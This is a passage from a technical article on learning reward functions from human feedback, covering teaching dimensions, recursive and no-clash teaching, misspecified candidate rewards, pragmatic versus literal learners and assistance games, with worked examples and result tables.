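Many rewards can lead to the same best behaviour, so it may take fewer comparisons to identify the behaviour than the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly how far the reward can vary. A reward R₂ has the same best policies as R₁ if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s),$$

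with equality for exactly those actions that are best under R₁. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the average is over possible next states.) The values of the states can change freely, and the reward for a bad action can be as low as we like.

To use this freedom in the answer table, the planner groups candidates that lead to the same behaviour and then rules out only the rivals outside the target's group. In the five-reward example, suppose the agent will face only the first two situations. R0, R3 and R4 then lead to the same behaviour, so when R0 is true, a teacher can convey that behaviour with two comparisons instead of four. The other targets still need only one each.

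The saving may also depend on who picks the pairs. Suppose the agent only has to find the best of ten items. A teacher still needs nine comparisons, because any item that hasn't lost might be the best and each comparison produces one loser. A learner can also find the best item in nine, by comparing the current winner with each new item, but it needs 22 for the full ranking.

Learners can use this when they choose questions. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that the usual method, choosing the questions that give the most information about the reward's parameters, can waste questions on differences that don't affect behaviour. They instead choose questions only about differences that matter for a chosen purpose, such as ranking behaviours correctly. Their method did better than the usual one in a synthetic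 environment, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

The same distinction matters for deciding when to stop. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues compared two stopping rules. One stops when the learner is sufficiently certain of the reward, and the other stops when the learner's policy probably loses little reward under the reward functions that remain plausible. The second rule was more reliable across several kinds of feedback.

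### Teaching behaviour by demonstration

Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made behaviour the target of teaching. It assumed a linear reward and defined the *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy as the set of reward weights under which that policy is optimal. Planes through the origin bound this region, just as they bound a cell, and each demonstration reveals some of the planes.

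Their example is a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, in which the agent has to reach the top left corner. When the agent starts in the top right corner, the best policy avoids the grey cell. A demonstration from that start reveals the whole class, in which both colours have negative weights and grey is bad enough to justify the detour. A demonstration from another cell shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so the two colours might still be equally bad.

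"Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" presents an algorithm that first finds the planes bounding the set of reward functions under which the best policy is optimal. It removes redundant planes by linear programming, then greedily picks demonstrations that cover the rest. The paper compares this algorithm with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the set of reward functions still possible. The reported results are averages over 20 random grids with eight features.

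| Method | Demonstrated actions | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method stopped too early. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the remaining weights must lie on a plane. A plane has zero volume, so the method measures no remaining uncertainty, although infinitely many different rewards may remain. A planner should therefore not treat zero volume as proof that the reward has been identified.

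Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the class give zero policy loss, provided the reward isn't the same in every state. This needs one more condition, because on the boundary of the class another action may tie with the right one, and a learner that breaks the tie wrongly can lose reward.

### How much each kind of feedback can rule out

Larian and colleagues extended this approach from demonstrations in one environment to four kinds of feedback in many environments. They also assumed a linear reward and measured ambiguity by the volume of weight space that fits the feedback.

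Comparisons narrow the possible rewards most when feedback is unlimited, while demonstrations narrow them most with a budget of five. With unlimited feedback in the small grid with two features, corrections came second, followed by demonstrations and then emergency stops. This order results from which trajectories each kind of feedback can compare. Comparisons can involve any two trajectories, while a correction compares two with the same start. A demonstration compares the best trajectory with the alternatives from its start, without ranking the alternatives against each other. An emergency stop only compares a trajectory with a version of itself that halts partway.

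The proofs show that unlimited comparisons always leave a region at least as small as the one left by any of the other three kinds of feedback. The region is strictly smaller only if at least one comparison rules out something that the other feedback does not. The proofs don't establish an order among the other three, although corrections always do at least as well as demonstrations because they can supply the same rankings.

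Larian and colleagues also varied the budget from one to 20, with 100 random samples of feedback for each setting. Demonstrations performed best throughout, and comparisons came close at 15 to 20. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off much earlier, because new ones mostly repeated what previous ones had shown. Comparisons therefore overtake demonstrations somewhere beyond 20 in this grid.

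This result is about randomly drawn feedback, so it doesn't show that a teacher should avoid comparisons. With two features and a finite menu, a teacher needs only two well-chosen comparisons, well within a budget of five.

### Ambiguity that another environment removes

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists adding environments as one way to learn more about a reward that comparisons only partly identify. Larian and colleagues prove why this can be necessary. Let V₁ be the span of the feature differences available in environment 1, meaning every vector made by scaling and adding them. If environment 2 has a feature difference outside V₁, then some wrong weights fit all possible feedback in environment 1 but not all the feedback in environment 2.

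Suppose a delivery robot's reward is 3 per minute saved plus 1 per unit of energy saved. In a flat town, every route that saves a minute also saves a unit of energy, so all feature differences are multiples of (1, 1). Comparisons there show only that the sum of the two weights is positive. The wrong weights (1, 3) give the same answers as the true weights (3, 1), however many routes the person compares.

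In a hilly town, one route may save one more minute than another but two fewer units of energy. The feature difference is (1, −2), and the first route is better under the true weights (3, 1) by 3 − 2 = 1. Under (1, 3) it is worse by 5, so this comparison rules those weights out. If the first route is also better in another pair with the difference (−1, 4), the two answers show that a minute is worth between two and four units of energy.

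The proof works the same way. It moves the true weights in a direction perpendicular to every feature difference in environment 1, here (−1, 1). This changes no answer in environment 1, but a large enough move changes an answer in environment 2. In this example, any move of more than 1/3 of (−1, 1) is enough.

The planner can check for this problem before collecting any feedback by counting the independent directions among the feature differences on the menu. If there are fewer independent directions than features, the menu can't determine all the weights, even up to scale. A menu that passes this check may still leave a large region of possible weights. Larian and colleagues drew 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid with two features and found that demonstrations of the best behaviour left a thin wedge of weights in some layouts and a much wider one in others.

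Skalse and colleagues go further, proving that if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward learned from behaviour alone may be arbitrarily wrong wherever a new environment works differently. In the example of the safe and risky actions, suppose a win is truly worth 11 and a loss −10. A learner that sees only the best action could believe that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, because the risky action averages 0.5 either way. In a new environment where the risky action wins only one time in ten, it averages −7.9 under the true reward but 0.1 under the learned one, so the agent wrongly takes the risk. Comparing outcomes would expose the mistake here, since losing is worse than playing safe under the true reward but equal to it under the learned one.

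### Choosing environments first, then feedback

The teaching algorithm of Larian and colleagues starts by listing every distinct constraint on the weights that any feedback in any training environment could provide. The two rounds of greedy covering then work as follows:

1. It repeatedly picks the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments offer all of them.
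2. Within those environments, it repeatedly picks the piece of feedback that covers the most remaining constraints, until none remain.

This order makes sense when environments are hard to set up. But it may use more feedback than necessary, because a different set of environments might need less. The algorithm as described also removes only duplicate constraints, whereas Brown and Niekum first removed every constraint that the others imply. The size of its teaching set is therefore an upper bound on the teaching dimension.

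Larian and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 gridworlds of 36 cells and on 50 grids with lava. The environments in each group shared one reward but had different layouts. In the lava grids, the reward weights were −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for being next to it and −0.05 per step. The researchers held out ten environments from each group, taught the agent in the others, and repeated this ten times. They measured *regret*, the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. A second teacher had the same feedback budget but drew its feedback evenly from the training environments.

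The algorithm's regret was zero for all four kinds of feedback in the held-out gridworlds and close to zero in the held-out lava grids. The other teacher did worse in every case. Larian and colleagues plot its regret on scales that go up to 30 for the gridworlds and 2 for the lava grids. The table gives the average number of environments the algorithm used, along with its mean regret on a map of all 50 lava grids.

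| Feedback | Gridworlds used | Lava grids used | Mean regret, lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 | 0.000 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 | 0.000 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.000 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 12.0 | 0.188 |

Little of the advantage comes from the number of environments. With comparisons, the other teacher used slightly more gridworlds (7.2 on average) but covered only a small fraction of the constraints. In the lava grids, its random comparisons did worse than its emergency stops. This is because two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, while people tend to stop an agent just before it enters lava.

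These results are for error-free feedback from a teacher who knows the true weights, in environments without randomness. The held-out layouts also came from the same generator as the training layouts, so the near-zero regret may not carry over to a very different environment.

### When the true reward is not on the list

If the true reward is not among the candidates, elimination can end with none left. This is the easier case to notice, but the planner still has to find the cause, because wrong answers can also empty the version space. Repeating the questions helps to separate the two causes, since a careless mistake will often disappear, while an answer that reflects a missing reward should stay the same.

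The planner can also look for cycles. If x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, no reward function fits, so adding candidates won't help. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, note that cycles can arise when developers pool answers from people who disagree. Suppose three people rank three outcomes from best to worst as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each person is consistent, but a majority of two to one prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Checking each person's answers separately shows whether disagreement caused the cycle.

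If the answers contain no cycle, some assignment of rewards to individual outcomes fits them, and the candidate class is probably too narrow. For linear rewards, linear programming can check whether any weights fit. If none do, at most d + 1 of the comparisons are needed to prove it, where d is the number of features. Suppose the delivery robot's owner prefers the first route in three pairs with the feature differences (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). These add up to (0, 0), so no weights can make the reward difference positive in all three pairs. In the third pair, the owner chose a route that saves less time and less energy, perhaps because the other passes a school. The planner can look for a missing feature in these three pairs.

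Real answers are seldom consistent enough for strict elimination. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) therefore has a robot estimate how well each candidate reward function explains a person's input. The robot moves a cup and represents three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When a person imperfectly demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the robot still found the right candidate, with fairly high confidence. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which isn't one of the features, confidence was low for every candidate. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input instead of adopting the best-fitting candidate.

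Elimination can also leave a single candidate that is wrong, and only further comparisons can expose it. If that candidate is wrong on 10% of pairs, 29 random comparisons have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it is wrong on 1%, the same chance requires 299 comparisons. These comparisons test the learned reward, while tests of the finished agent also show whether its behaviour follows that reward.

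Adding candidates makes it more likely that the true reward is on the list, but it can also make an omission harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer class can explain more inputs that are really about something else, so the robot needs more, and more varied, input to detect the mismatch. If the five-reward example listed all 16 possible rows, no answers could empty the version space.

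## Lowering the count by telling the learner that the teacher is helpful

In the five-reward example, the teacher needs four comparisons to teach R0 because a literal learner infers nothing from the choice of pairs. A learner that expects the teacher to be helpful can settle on R0 after a single *a* answer, because if the target were another reward, the teacher would have shown that reward's exceptional pair. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, use a class with the same pattern to argue that the classical teaching dimension doesn't always capture cooperation.

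### Teaching the easy candidates first

Zilles and colleagues define the *recursive teaching dimension* (RTD) by a procedure:

1. Find the candidates with the smallest teaching sets, and write down the size of those sets.
2. Remove these candidates from the list.
3. Repeat with the candidates that remain, which now have fewer rivals, until the list is empty.

The RTD is the largest size written down. Of the five rewards, R1 to R4 need one comparison each in the first round. Once they are removed, R0 is the only candidate left and needs no comparisons. The RTD is therefore 1, while the teaching dimension is 4. The average number of comparisons over the five candidates falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

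In this scheme, the teacher shows the exceptional pair for R1 to R4 and nothing for R0. The learner assumes R0 unless a comparison contradicts it, but has to know when the teacher has finished, because silence could also mean that the teaching hasn't started. To avoid relying on silence, the teacher can show any one *a* answer for R0, which leaves the worst case at 1.

An earlier model by Balbach uses only the number of comparisons. R1 to R4 need one each, so a learner who receives a second comparison can infer that the target is R0. R0 therefore needs two. Zilles and colleagues prove that the RTD never exceeds Balbach's count.

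The reduction can be much larger. A literal learner needs six comparisons to identify one of the acceptable rectangles from the earlier example. A learner that always assumes the smallest rectangle that fits needs only the two comparisons for opposite corners, even with more than two settings. Zilles and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that require some yes-or-no features to be present and others to be absent. With ten features, a literal learner may need 1,024 examples, but the RTD is 2. For most of these rules, the teacher shows two acceptable outcomes that agree only on the features the rule mentions.

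Some classes allow no saving. Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, gives an equivalent formula, in which TD(R, B) is the size of R's smallest teaching set when only the candidates in B are possible:

$$\mathrm{RTD}(C) = \max_{B \subseteq C}\ \min_{R \in B}\ \mathrm{TD}(R, B).$$

The procedure has to remove some member of B first, while all the others are still on the list, so it needs at least as many comparisons as the easiest member of B does. Every ranking of ten items needs nine comparisons, so the RTD for these rankings is also nine. If all 16 rows of the four-pair menu are possible, each needs four comparisons, and the RTD is four.

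### Preference-based teaching

In *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017), the learner has an order over the candidate rewards and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the comparisons. "Preference" here means this order, not a person's choice between two outcomes. The teacher has to rule out every rival except those ranked below the target. The *preference-based teaching dimension* is the number of comparisons needed for the hardest target, under the order that makes this number smallest.

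For a finite class, this number equals the RTD. The recursive procedure gives an order if the learner prefers candidates that are removed later, so R0, which is removed last, is the most preferred. Conversely, given an order, we can remove candidates from least to most preferred. The teacher then has to distinguish each candidate only from the more preferred ones, which are those still on the list.

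The preference-based dimension and the RTD can differ for infinite classes. Suppose a person accepts every level of a setting from 0 through some threshold a, which can be any number that is at least 0 and less than 1. If the learner prefers lower thresholds, one comparison showing that level a is acceptable identifies the threshold. The recursive procedure can't start, because no threshold has a finite teaching set. Other thresholds always lie between a and any unacceptable level the teacher shows. Gao and colleagues therefore give this class a preference-based dimension of 1 and an infinite RTD.

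### When a helpful choice becomes a code

A prearranged code is useless with a literal learner, but it can work with one that draws conclusions from the choice of pairs. For example, a1 beating b1 could stand for R2, and a3 beating b3 could stand for R4. Researchers call such agreements coding tricks or *collusion*. To exclude them, most later work on teaching uses a condition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. It requires that the teacher's comparisons be true of the target, and that the learner still name the target no matter which other true comparisons someone adds.

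The code above fails this test because both answers are true under R2 and under R4, so a learner that sees both answers would have to name both rewards. Preference-based teaching passes because the teacher's comparisons have ruled out every candidate the learner could choose over the target, and further true answers can't restore any of them.

The condition protects the learner against extra comparisons but not against missing ones. If the target is R2 and the teacher leaves out the second pair, the learner stays with R0, and further *a* answers never correct this mistake. The low count therefore depends on the teacher choosing pairs as the learner expects.

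### No-clash teaching

Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles asked in 2019 how low the count can go under the Goldman–Mathias condition. Suppose the teacher uses the comparisons T(R) for each candidate R. Two candidates R and R′ *clash* if T(R) fits R′ and T(R′) fits R. The *no-clash teaching dimension* (NCTD) is

$$\mathrm{NCTD}(C) = \min_{T\ \text{without clashes}}\ \max_{R \in C} |T(R)|.$$

*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the no-clash teaching dimension as the optimal count when the learner receives all the comparisons together and must keep its answer if shown extra comparisons that fit it. Two candidate reward functions clash if each fits the comparisons chosen to teach the other. Showing both sets at once would then give comparisons that fit both candidates, and the learner would have to name both. If no candidates clash, the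 learner can pick the candidate that fits everything shown and whose own set is among the comparisons, because there is never more than one such candidate.

For a finite class, the measures have this order:

$$\mathrm{NCTD} \le \mathrm{RTD} = \text{preference-based dimension} \le \mathrm{TD}.$$

The last inequality holds because a candidate never has more rivals in a round of the recursive procedure than it had on the full list. The first holds because no two candidates clash. If the procedure removes them in different rounds, the teaching set of the earlier one rules out the later one. If it removes them in the same round, each one's teaching set rules out the other.

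The NCTD can be strictly smaller. For rankings of three items, literal and recursive teaching both need two comparisons, but the following scheme needs only one.

| Ranking, best first | The teacher shows |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | x beats y |
| y, x, z | x beats z |
| y, z, x | y beats z |
| z, y, x | y beats x |
| z, x, y | z beats x |
| x, z, y | z beats y |

There are six possible answers and six rankings, so each answer stands for a different ranking. No two rankings clash, even though this looks like a code. For example, "x beats y", the comparison for the ranking x, y, z, also fits x, z, y, but the comparison for x, z, y is "z beats y", which doesn't fit x, y, z.

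### Which agreements are fair

Zilles and colleagues propose a different test for collusion. A scheme may depend on the answer table but not on the order of its rows and columns, or on which of a pair's two answers comes first. The ranking scheme fails this test. To teach the ranking x, y, z, the teacher could just as well show that y beats z, and the table gives no reason to choose one comparison over the other, so the teacher and learner have to agree in advance on which to use.

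*Subset teaching*, another model from the same paper, passes the renaming test but fails the Goldman–Mathias condition. The teacher shows only part of the target's smallest teaching set, choosing a part that isn't contained in any other candidate's smallest teaching set. Both sides can repeat this reasoning with the shortened sets. Suppose a setting has levels 1 to 3, and a person accepts either all levels from some point upwards or none. "Level 1 is unacceptable" can then stand for accepting levels 2 and 3, and "level 3 is acceptable" for accepting only level 3. Both statements are true in both cases, so a learner that sees both can't tell which was the original message.

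Adding a candidate to the list can also lower the count under subset teaching. Zilles and colleagues give a class of 15 candidates that needs four comparisons in the worst case, but only two after they add a sixteenth candidate. Omitting a candidate can therefore make the count too high. The RTD never falls when the planner adds candidates to the same menu.

Recursive teaching passes both tests. Gao and colleagues note that "coding trick" has no generally accepted definition, partly because teaching an exact learner always involves some decoding. When a person will choose the comparisons, a practical test is whether they could follow the scheme without a codebook. A person could easily follow "Show me the exception, if there is one", but would need a codebook for the table of six rankings.

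### How the count falls in the Warmuth class

Mansouri and colleagues place these models in one framework that distinguishes them by what the learner's order may depend on. They illustrate it with the Warmuth class, the smallest class whose RTD exceeds its VC dimension. The class has ten candidates and five pairs, and the answer to each pair is *a* or *b*.

| Candidate | Answers to pairs 1–5 | Candidate | Answers to pairs 1–5 |
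|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | b b a a a | W6 | b b a b a |
| W2 | a b b a a | W7 | a b b a b |
| W3 | a a b b a | W8 | b a b b a |
| W4 | a a a b b | W9 | a b a b b |
| W5 | b a a a b | W10 | b a b a b |

A literal learner needs three comparisons to identify any candidate, because any two answers fit at least two candidates. For example, *b* on pairs 1 and 2 fits both W1 and W6. The recursive procedure therefore can't remove any candidate with two comparisons, so a fixed order doesn't help, and the RTD is also 3.

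Two comparisons are enough in the no-clash model, where the order may depend on which candidates remain. Given *b* on pairs 2 and 4, only W6 and W9 remain, and the learner picks W6. In other situations, it picks W9 over W7, W7 over W10, W10 over W8, and W8 over W6. These choices form a cycle, so no fixed order could produce them.

The order can instead depend on the learner's current guess. The teacher shows one comparison at a time and sees the new guess after each. Suppose the learner starts with W1 and always moves to the remaining candidate that differs from its current guess on the fewest pairs. To teach W10, the teacher shows *b* on pair 5, which moves the learner to W5, and then *b* on pair 3, which moves it to W10. With this rule, the teacher needs at most two comparisons to teach any candidate. The rule is a natural way to learn and doesn't require a codebook.

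If the order depends on both the current guess and the remaining candidates, one comparison is enough. Each of the ten possible answers stands for a different one of the ten candidates. The answer *b* on pair 1 stands for W1, and *a* on pair 3 stands for W6, although both answers are true of both candidates. A learner that sees both answers ends up with the candidate that the first one stands for.

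This breaks the Goldman–Mathias condition, which ignores the order of the comparisons. Mansouri and colleagues use a weaker condition for sequential teaching, under which a learner that has reached a single favourite must keep it as long as the answers agree with it. They acknowledge that collusion in sequential teaching is not well understood. A stricter rule, "win-stay, lose-shift", makes the learner keep every guess that still fits, including its starting guess. One comparison is then too few, because a learner that starts at W1 can leave it only after one of the five answers that contradict it, and so can reach at most five of the other nine candidates in one step.

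The table compares the worst-case counts. The sequential models always show at least one comparison.

| The learner's order may depend on | Five rewards | Rankings of three items | Warmuth class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (literal learner, no order) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The candidates only (recursive, preference-based) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The remaining candidates (no-clash) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The current guess | 1 | 2 | 2 |
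| The current guess and the remaining candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More information doesn't always lower the count. Mansouri and colleagues prove that for some classes the count is lower when the order depends on the remaining candidates, and for others when it depends on the current guess.

### A bound from the VC dimension

The classical teaching dimension can be 1,000 when the VC dimension is 1. Hu, Wu, Li and Wang proved in 2017, however, that the RTD is at most a constant times the square of the VC dimension. The same bound holds for the NCTD because it is never larger than the RTD.

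The true relationship between the RTD and the VC dimension may be closer. Simon cites a class whose RTD is at least 5/3 times its VC dimension, but it is not known whether the RTD is always at most some fixed multiple of the VC dimension. Simon confirmed that it is for two families of classes built from graphs, in which the RTD either equals the VC dimension or is one less.

For sequential teaching, Mansouri and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed is at most the VC dimension if the learner's order can depend on both its current guess and the remaining candidates. Each comparison contradicts the current guess and moves the learner to a group of candidates with a lower VC dimension. This order has to be built specifically for the class. Even then, if all 2^d combinations of answers to d pairs are possible, the count is at least of order d/log d.

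It is also unknown whether the NCTD can exceed the VC dimension. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announced a proof that it can't, but the argument has a gap. For a class of VC dimension d, their procedure must always find d answers that fit exactly one remaining candidate. The Warmuth class has a VC dimension of 2, but every pair of answers fits at least two candidates, so the procedure can't start. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still list the question as open. They prove that the NCTD is at most 1 for any class of up to five candidates. Any five rewards that the menu can separate therefore have a no-clash scheme with at most one comparison per reward.

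*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about compressing an existing set of comparisons. For a VC dimension of d, about d² log² d comparisons and a short note are enough to recover all the answers in a set of any size. AI agents at Google found the proof. Compression can keep only comparisons that are already in the set, whereas recursive teaching can use the whole menu.

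### What this means for linear rewards

For linear rewards with d features, the VC dimension is at most d because at least one combination of answers is impossible for any d + 1 pairs. Any d + 1 feature differences are linearly dependent, so we can multiply them by numbers that are not all zero and get a sum of zero. Because the reward is linear, the same sum of the reward differences must also be zero. But it would be positive if the first outcome were better in every pair with a positive multiplier and the second were better in every pair with a negative one, so that combination of answers is impossible.

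The RTD is therefore at most of order d², however many candidates the planner lists and however many pairs are on the menu. A direct construction lowers this to d. With three features, it works as follows:

1. The teacher always starts with the same pair. Its answer shows on which side of one plane the weights lie. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so we can draw the cells on that side as regions of a flat map. Each remaining pair is a straight line on this map.
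2. The learner prefers the region whose lowest point is furthest down the map. To teach a region, the teacher shows the two lines that meet at its lowest corner. Every other region that fits these answers has a higher lowest point.
3. Some regions extend downwards without end. The learner prefers these to all others and ranks them from left to right. The teacher needs to show only the left boundary of the target, or nothing if it is the leftmost.

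The teacher needs at most three comparisons. With d features, the map has d − 1 dimensions and the limit is d comparisons. If too many lines meet at one point, we can shift them slightly. This keeps all the existing candidates and may add new ones, so it can't lower the RTD. The limit of d therefore also holds for the original menu.

A counting rule that Simon reports shows that this is often the best possible result. A class with an RTD of r on a menu of n pairs has at most

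$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}$$

candidates. With three features and 100 pairs in general position there are 9,902 cells, while r = 2 allows only 5,051. The RTD is therefore exactly 3. In the same way, it is exactly d for any menu of at least d pairs in general position, if all weights are possible.

In the pyramid example with three features, a literal learner may need to see all n pairs, while a learner who knows the teacher is helpful needs at most three. With ten features and 1,000 pairs, the literal learner needs 18 comparisons on average, and the learner who knows the teacher is helpful needs at most 10. But being "furthest down the map" is unrelated to how likely or natural a reward is. The construction suits a program that teaches another program, since a person choosing comparisons would have to know where the corners are.

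If the teacher can make up any feature difference, the count doesn't have to grow with the number of features. Gao and colleagues show that six examples are enough to teach a learner with a suitable order any half-space exactly, in any number of dimensions. The possible answers of a linear reward form such a half-space. One example can contain a lot of information because the teacher can choose each of its d coordinates freely.

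### Computing these counts

Each round of the recursive procedure looks for smallest teaching sets, which is NP-hard in general. Checking whether the RTD is at most some small k is easier. The planner removes every candidate that has a teaching set of at most k pairs against those still on the list, and repeats this until it can remove no more. The RTD is at most k exactly when the list is empty at the end. Otherwise, the remaining candidates prove that k is too small. With 100 pairs, the planner has to check at most 5,051 sets of pairs for each candidate in each round if k = 2, and at most about 79 million if k = 5.

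Any order of removing candidates gives a valid teaching scheme, so the planner doesn't have to find the best one. The size of the scheme's largest teaching set is an upper bound on the recursive teaching dimension (RTD). If exact search for the smallest teaching sets is too slow, greedy set cover can find a set for each candidate that distinguishes it from those that remain.

No-clash teaching has no such shortcut unless P = NP. Khazaliya and Kuske prove that deciding whether the NCTD is at most 1 is NP-complete. This holds even for classes built from planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges), where each candidate is a point together with its neighbours. If the class contains every such neighbourhood in a planar graph, two comparisons are always enough.

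## Checking whether teacher and learner really read each other correctly

Recursive teaching lets a learner conclude R0 from a single *a* answer, but only if the teacher always shows the exception when there is one. People are less reliable, so cognitive scientists model a helpful teacher as more likely to choose a pair the more informative it is. They call such a teacher *pedagogic*, and they call a learner *pragmatic* if it takes the teacher's choice into account. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, report that chosen examples work best when learners know that someone chose them to teach. If a learner wrongly believes this, the same reasoning can mislead it badly.

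### Applying Bayes' rule to the choice of pair

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, describe a teacher who reasons about a literal learner. Let P_L(R | x) be the probability that the literal learner gives to the true reward R after seeing pair x with its answer. The teacher picks pair x with probability

$$P_T(x \mid R) = \frac{P_L(R \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'} P_L(R \mid x')^{\alpha}}.$$

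The power α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative pairs. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and at α = 1 it picks pairs in proportion to the literal learner's belief in the target. When α is large, the teacher almost always picks the best pair.

The pragmatic learner uses Bayes' rule to draw inferences from the teacher's choice of pair as well as from the answer. It removes the candidate reward functions that disagree with the answer, then multiplies the prior probability of each remaining candidate R by P_T(x | R), the probability that a teacher of R would have picked the pair x.

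Suppose the five rewards are equally likely and the teacher shows that a1 beats b1. This rules out R1. If R0 were true, every pair would leave the literal learner with a belief of 1/4 in it, so the teacher would pick each pair with probability 1/4. If R2 were true, the second pair would raise the belief in R2 to 1 and the other pairs only to 1/4, so the teacher would pick the first pair with probability 1/(4^α + 3). The same holds for R3 and R4. The pragmatic learner's belief in R0 is therefore

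$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 3/(4^{\alpha} + 3)} = \frac{4^{\alpha} + 3}{4^{\alpha} + 15}.$$

| α | Chance that a teacher of R2 shows the exception | Belief in R0 after one *a* answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal learner) | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 84% | 61% |
| 4 | 99% | 96% |

The reasoning can go further, with a teacher who expects a pragmatic learner, a learner who expects that teacher, and so on, but the number of rounds matters far less than the value of α. At α = 1, the second round raises the belief in R0 from 37% to 39%, and further rounds never take it above 40%.

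### When chance picked the pairs

Now suppose R2 is true and the pairs are random, but the learner assumes α = 4. Three times in four, the first pair shown is not pair 2, so the answer is *a* and the learner becomes 96% sure of R0. Its belief in R2 falls from 20% to 1.5%. Across all five rewards, R0 is true only 25% of the time after an *a* answer, which is the probability a literal learner would give it.

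The harm comes from stopping too early. If both learners had to name a reward after one random comparison, each would be right 40% of the time, because an *a* answer leaves four equally likely candidates and any guess among them is as good as another. The literal learner still gives those four equal probability and can ask for more comparisons, but a pragmatic learner that stops at 95% confidence never sees the comparison that would have corrected it.

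The opposite mistake is milder. A literal learner with a helpful teacher asks for up to three unnecessary comparisons but still learns the right reward.

A planner can test the assumption before relying on it by asking people to teach a known target, such as R2, and recording how often they show the exception first. Call this share s. If the misses fall evenly on the other three pairs, and the same share applies to R1, R3 and R4, the belief in R0 that one *a* answer justifies is

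$$\frac{1}{1 + 4(1 - s)}.$$

If people show the exception 90% of the time, this is 71%. To justify 95%, they would have to show it 98.7% of the time. The planner would need 227 trials without a miss to confirm a rate that high with 95% confidence. That is a lot of work to save three comparisons, unless many later learners will use the same kind of teacher.

### Assistance games

Teaching a reward is a special case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, also called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to act informatively and the machine a reason to learn from the person's actions. In the comparison version, the person shows a pair with its true answer, the machine names a reward function, and both score a point if it is right.

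Solving such games exactly is usually impractical, because the machine has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one round of pragmatic reasoning is enough. In their example, a building game, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add one. The "side shape" needs both new blocks at the side, while the "tall shape" needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

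Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the side shape. A person building that shape alone would have to place the next block at the side, while a person building the tall shape alone could place it at the side or on top. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the side shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. This is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. A person who wants the side shape can't get it by starting on top either, because the robot then becomes sure of the tall shape.

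A pragmatic robot assumes the person anticipates how a literal robot would respond, including its occasional mistakes. For the tall shape, starting on top is the clearer signal, with an expected score of 1.76 versus 1.32 for starting at the side if the literal robot is fairly error-prone. Such a person would start at the side only for the side shape, so the pragmatic robot can read a block at the side as a request for that shape.

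Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* if it meets two conditions. The person's best signals for each goal must differ from the best signals for every other goal, and sending them must not make the team do worse than it would if the robot already knew the goal. They prove that one round of responses, in which the person responds to the literal robot and the robot responds to that person, is then optimal for the whole game. No pair of strategies can do better, since the team does as well as it would with a fully informed robot.

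If all pairs take equal effort to show, the five-reward example meets both conditions, and the best signals are those of recursive teaching. If all 16 rows are possible, the first condition fails, because four pairs with two answers each give only eight signals for 16 rewards.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that the person always picks the action with the highest expected score, however small its advantage. If the imagined literal robot in the building game is ten times as precise, the advantage of starting on top for the tall shape shrinks from 0.44 to 0.0025 points. A person is unlikely to notice such a small difference, though the convention might still seem natural for other reasons. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only on simulated players.

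### The cost of assuming a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which wrong assumption is worse. For any game with a shared payoff, they prove that the four pairings have a fixed order, from best to worst:

1. a pedagogic person with a pragmatic learner
2. a pedagogic person with a literal learner
3. a literal person, who does not try to teach, with a literal learner
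4. a literal person with a pragmatic learner

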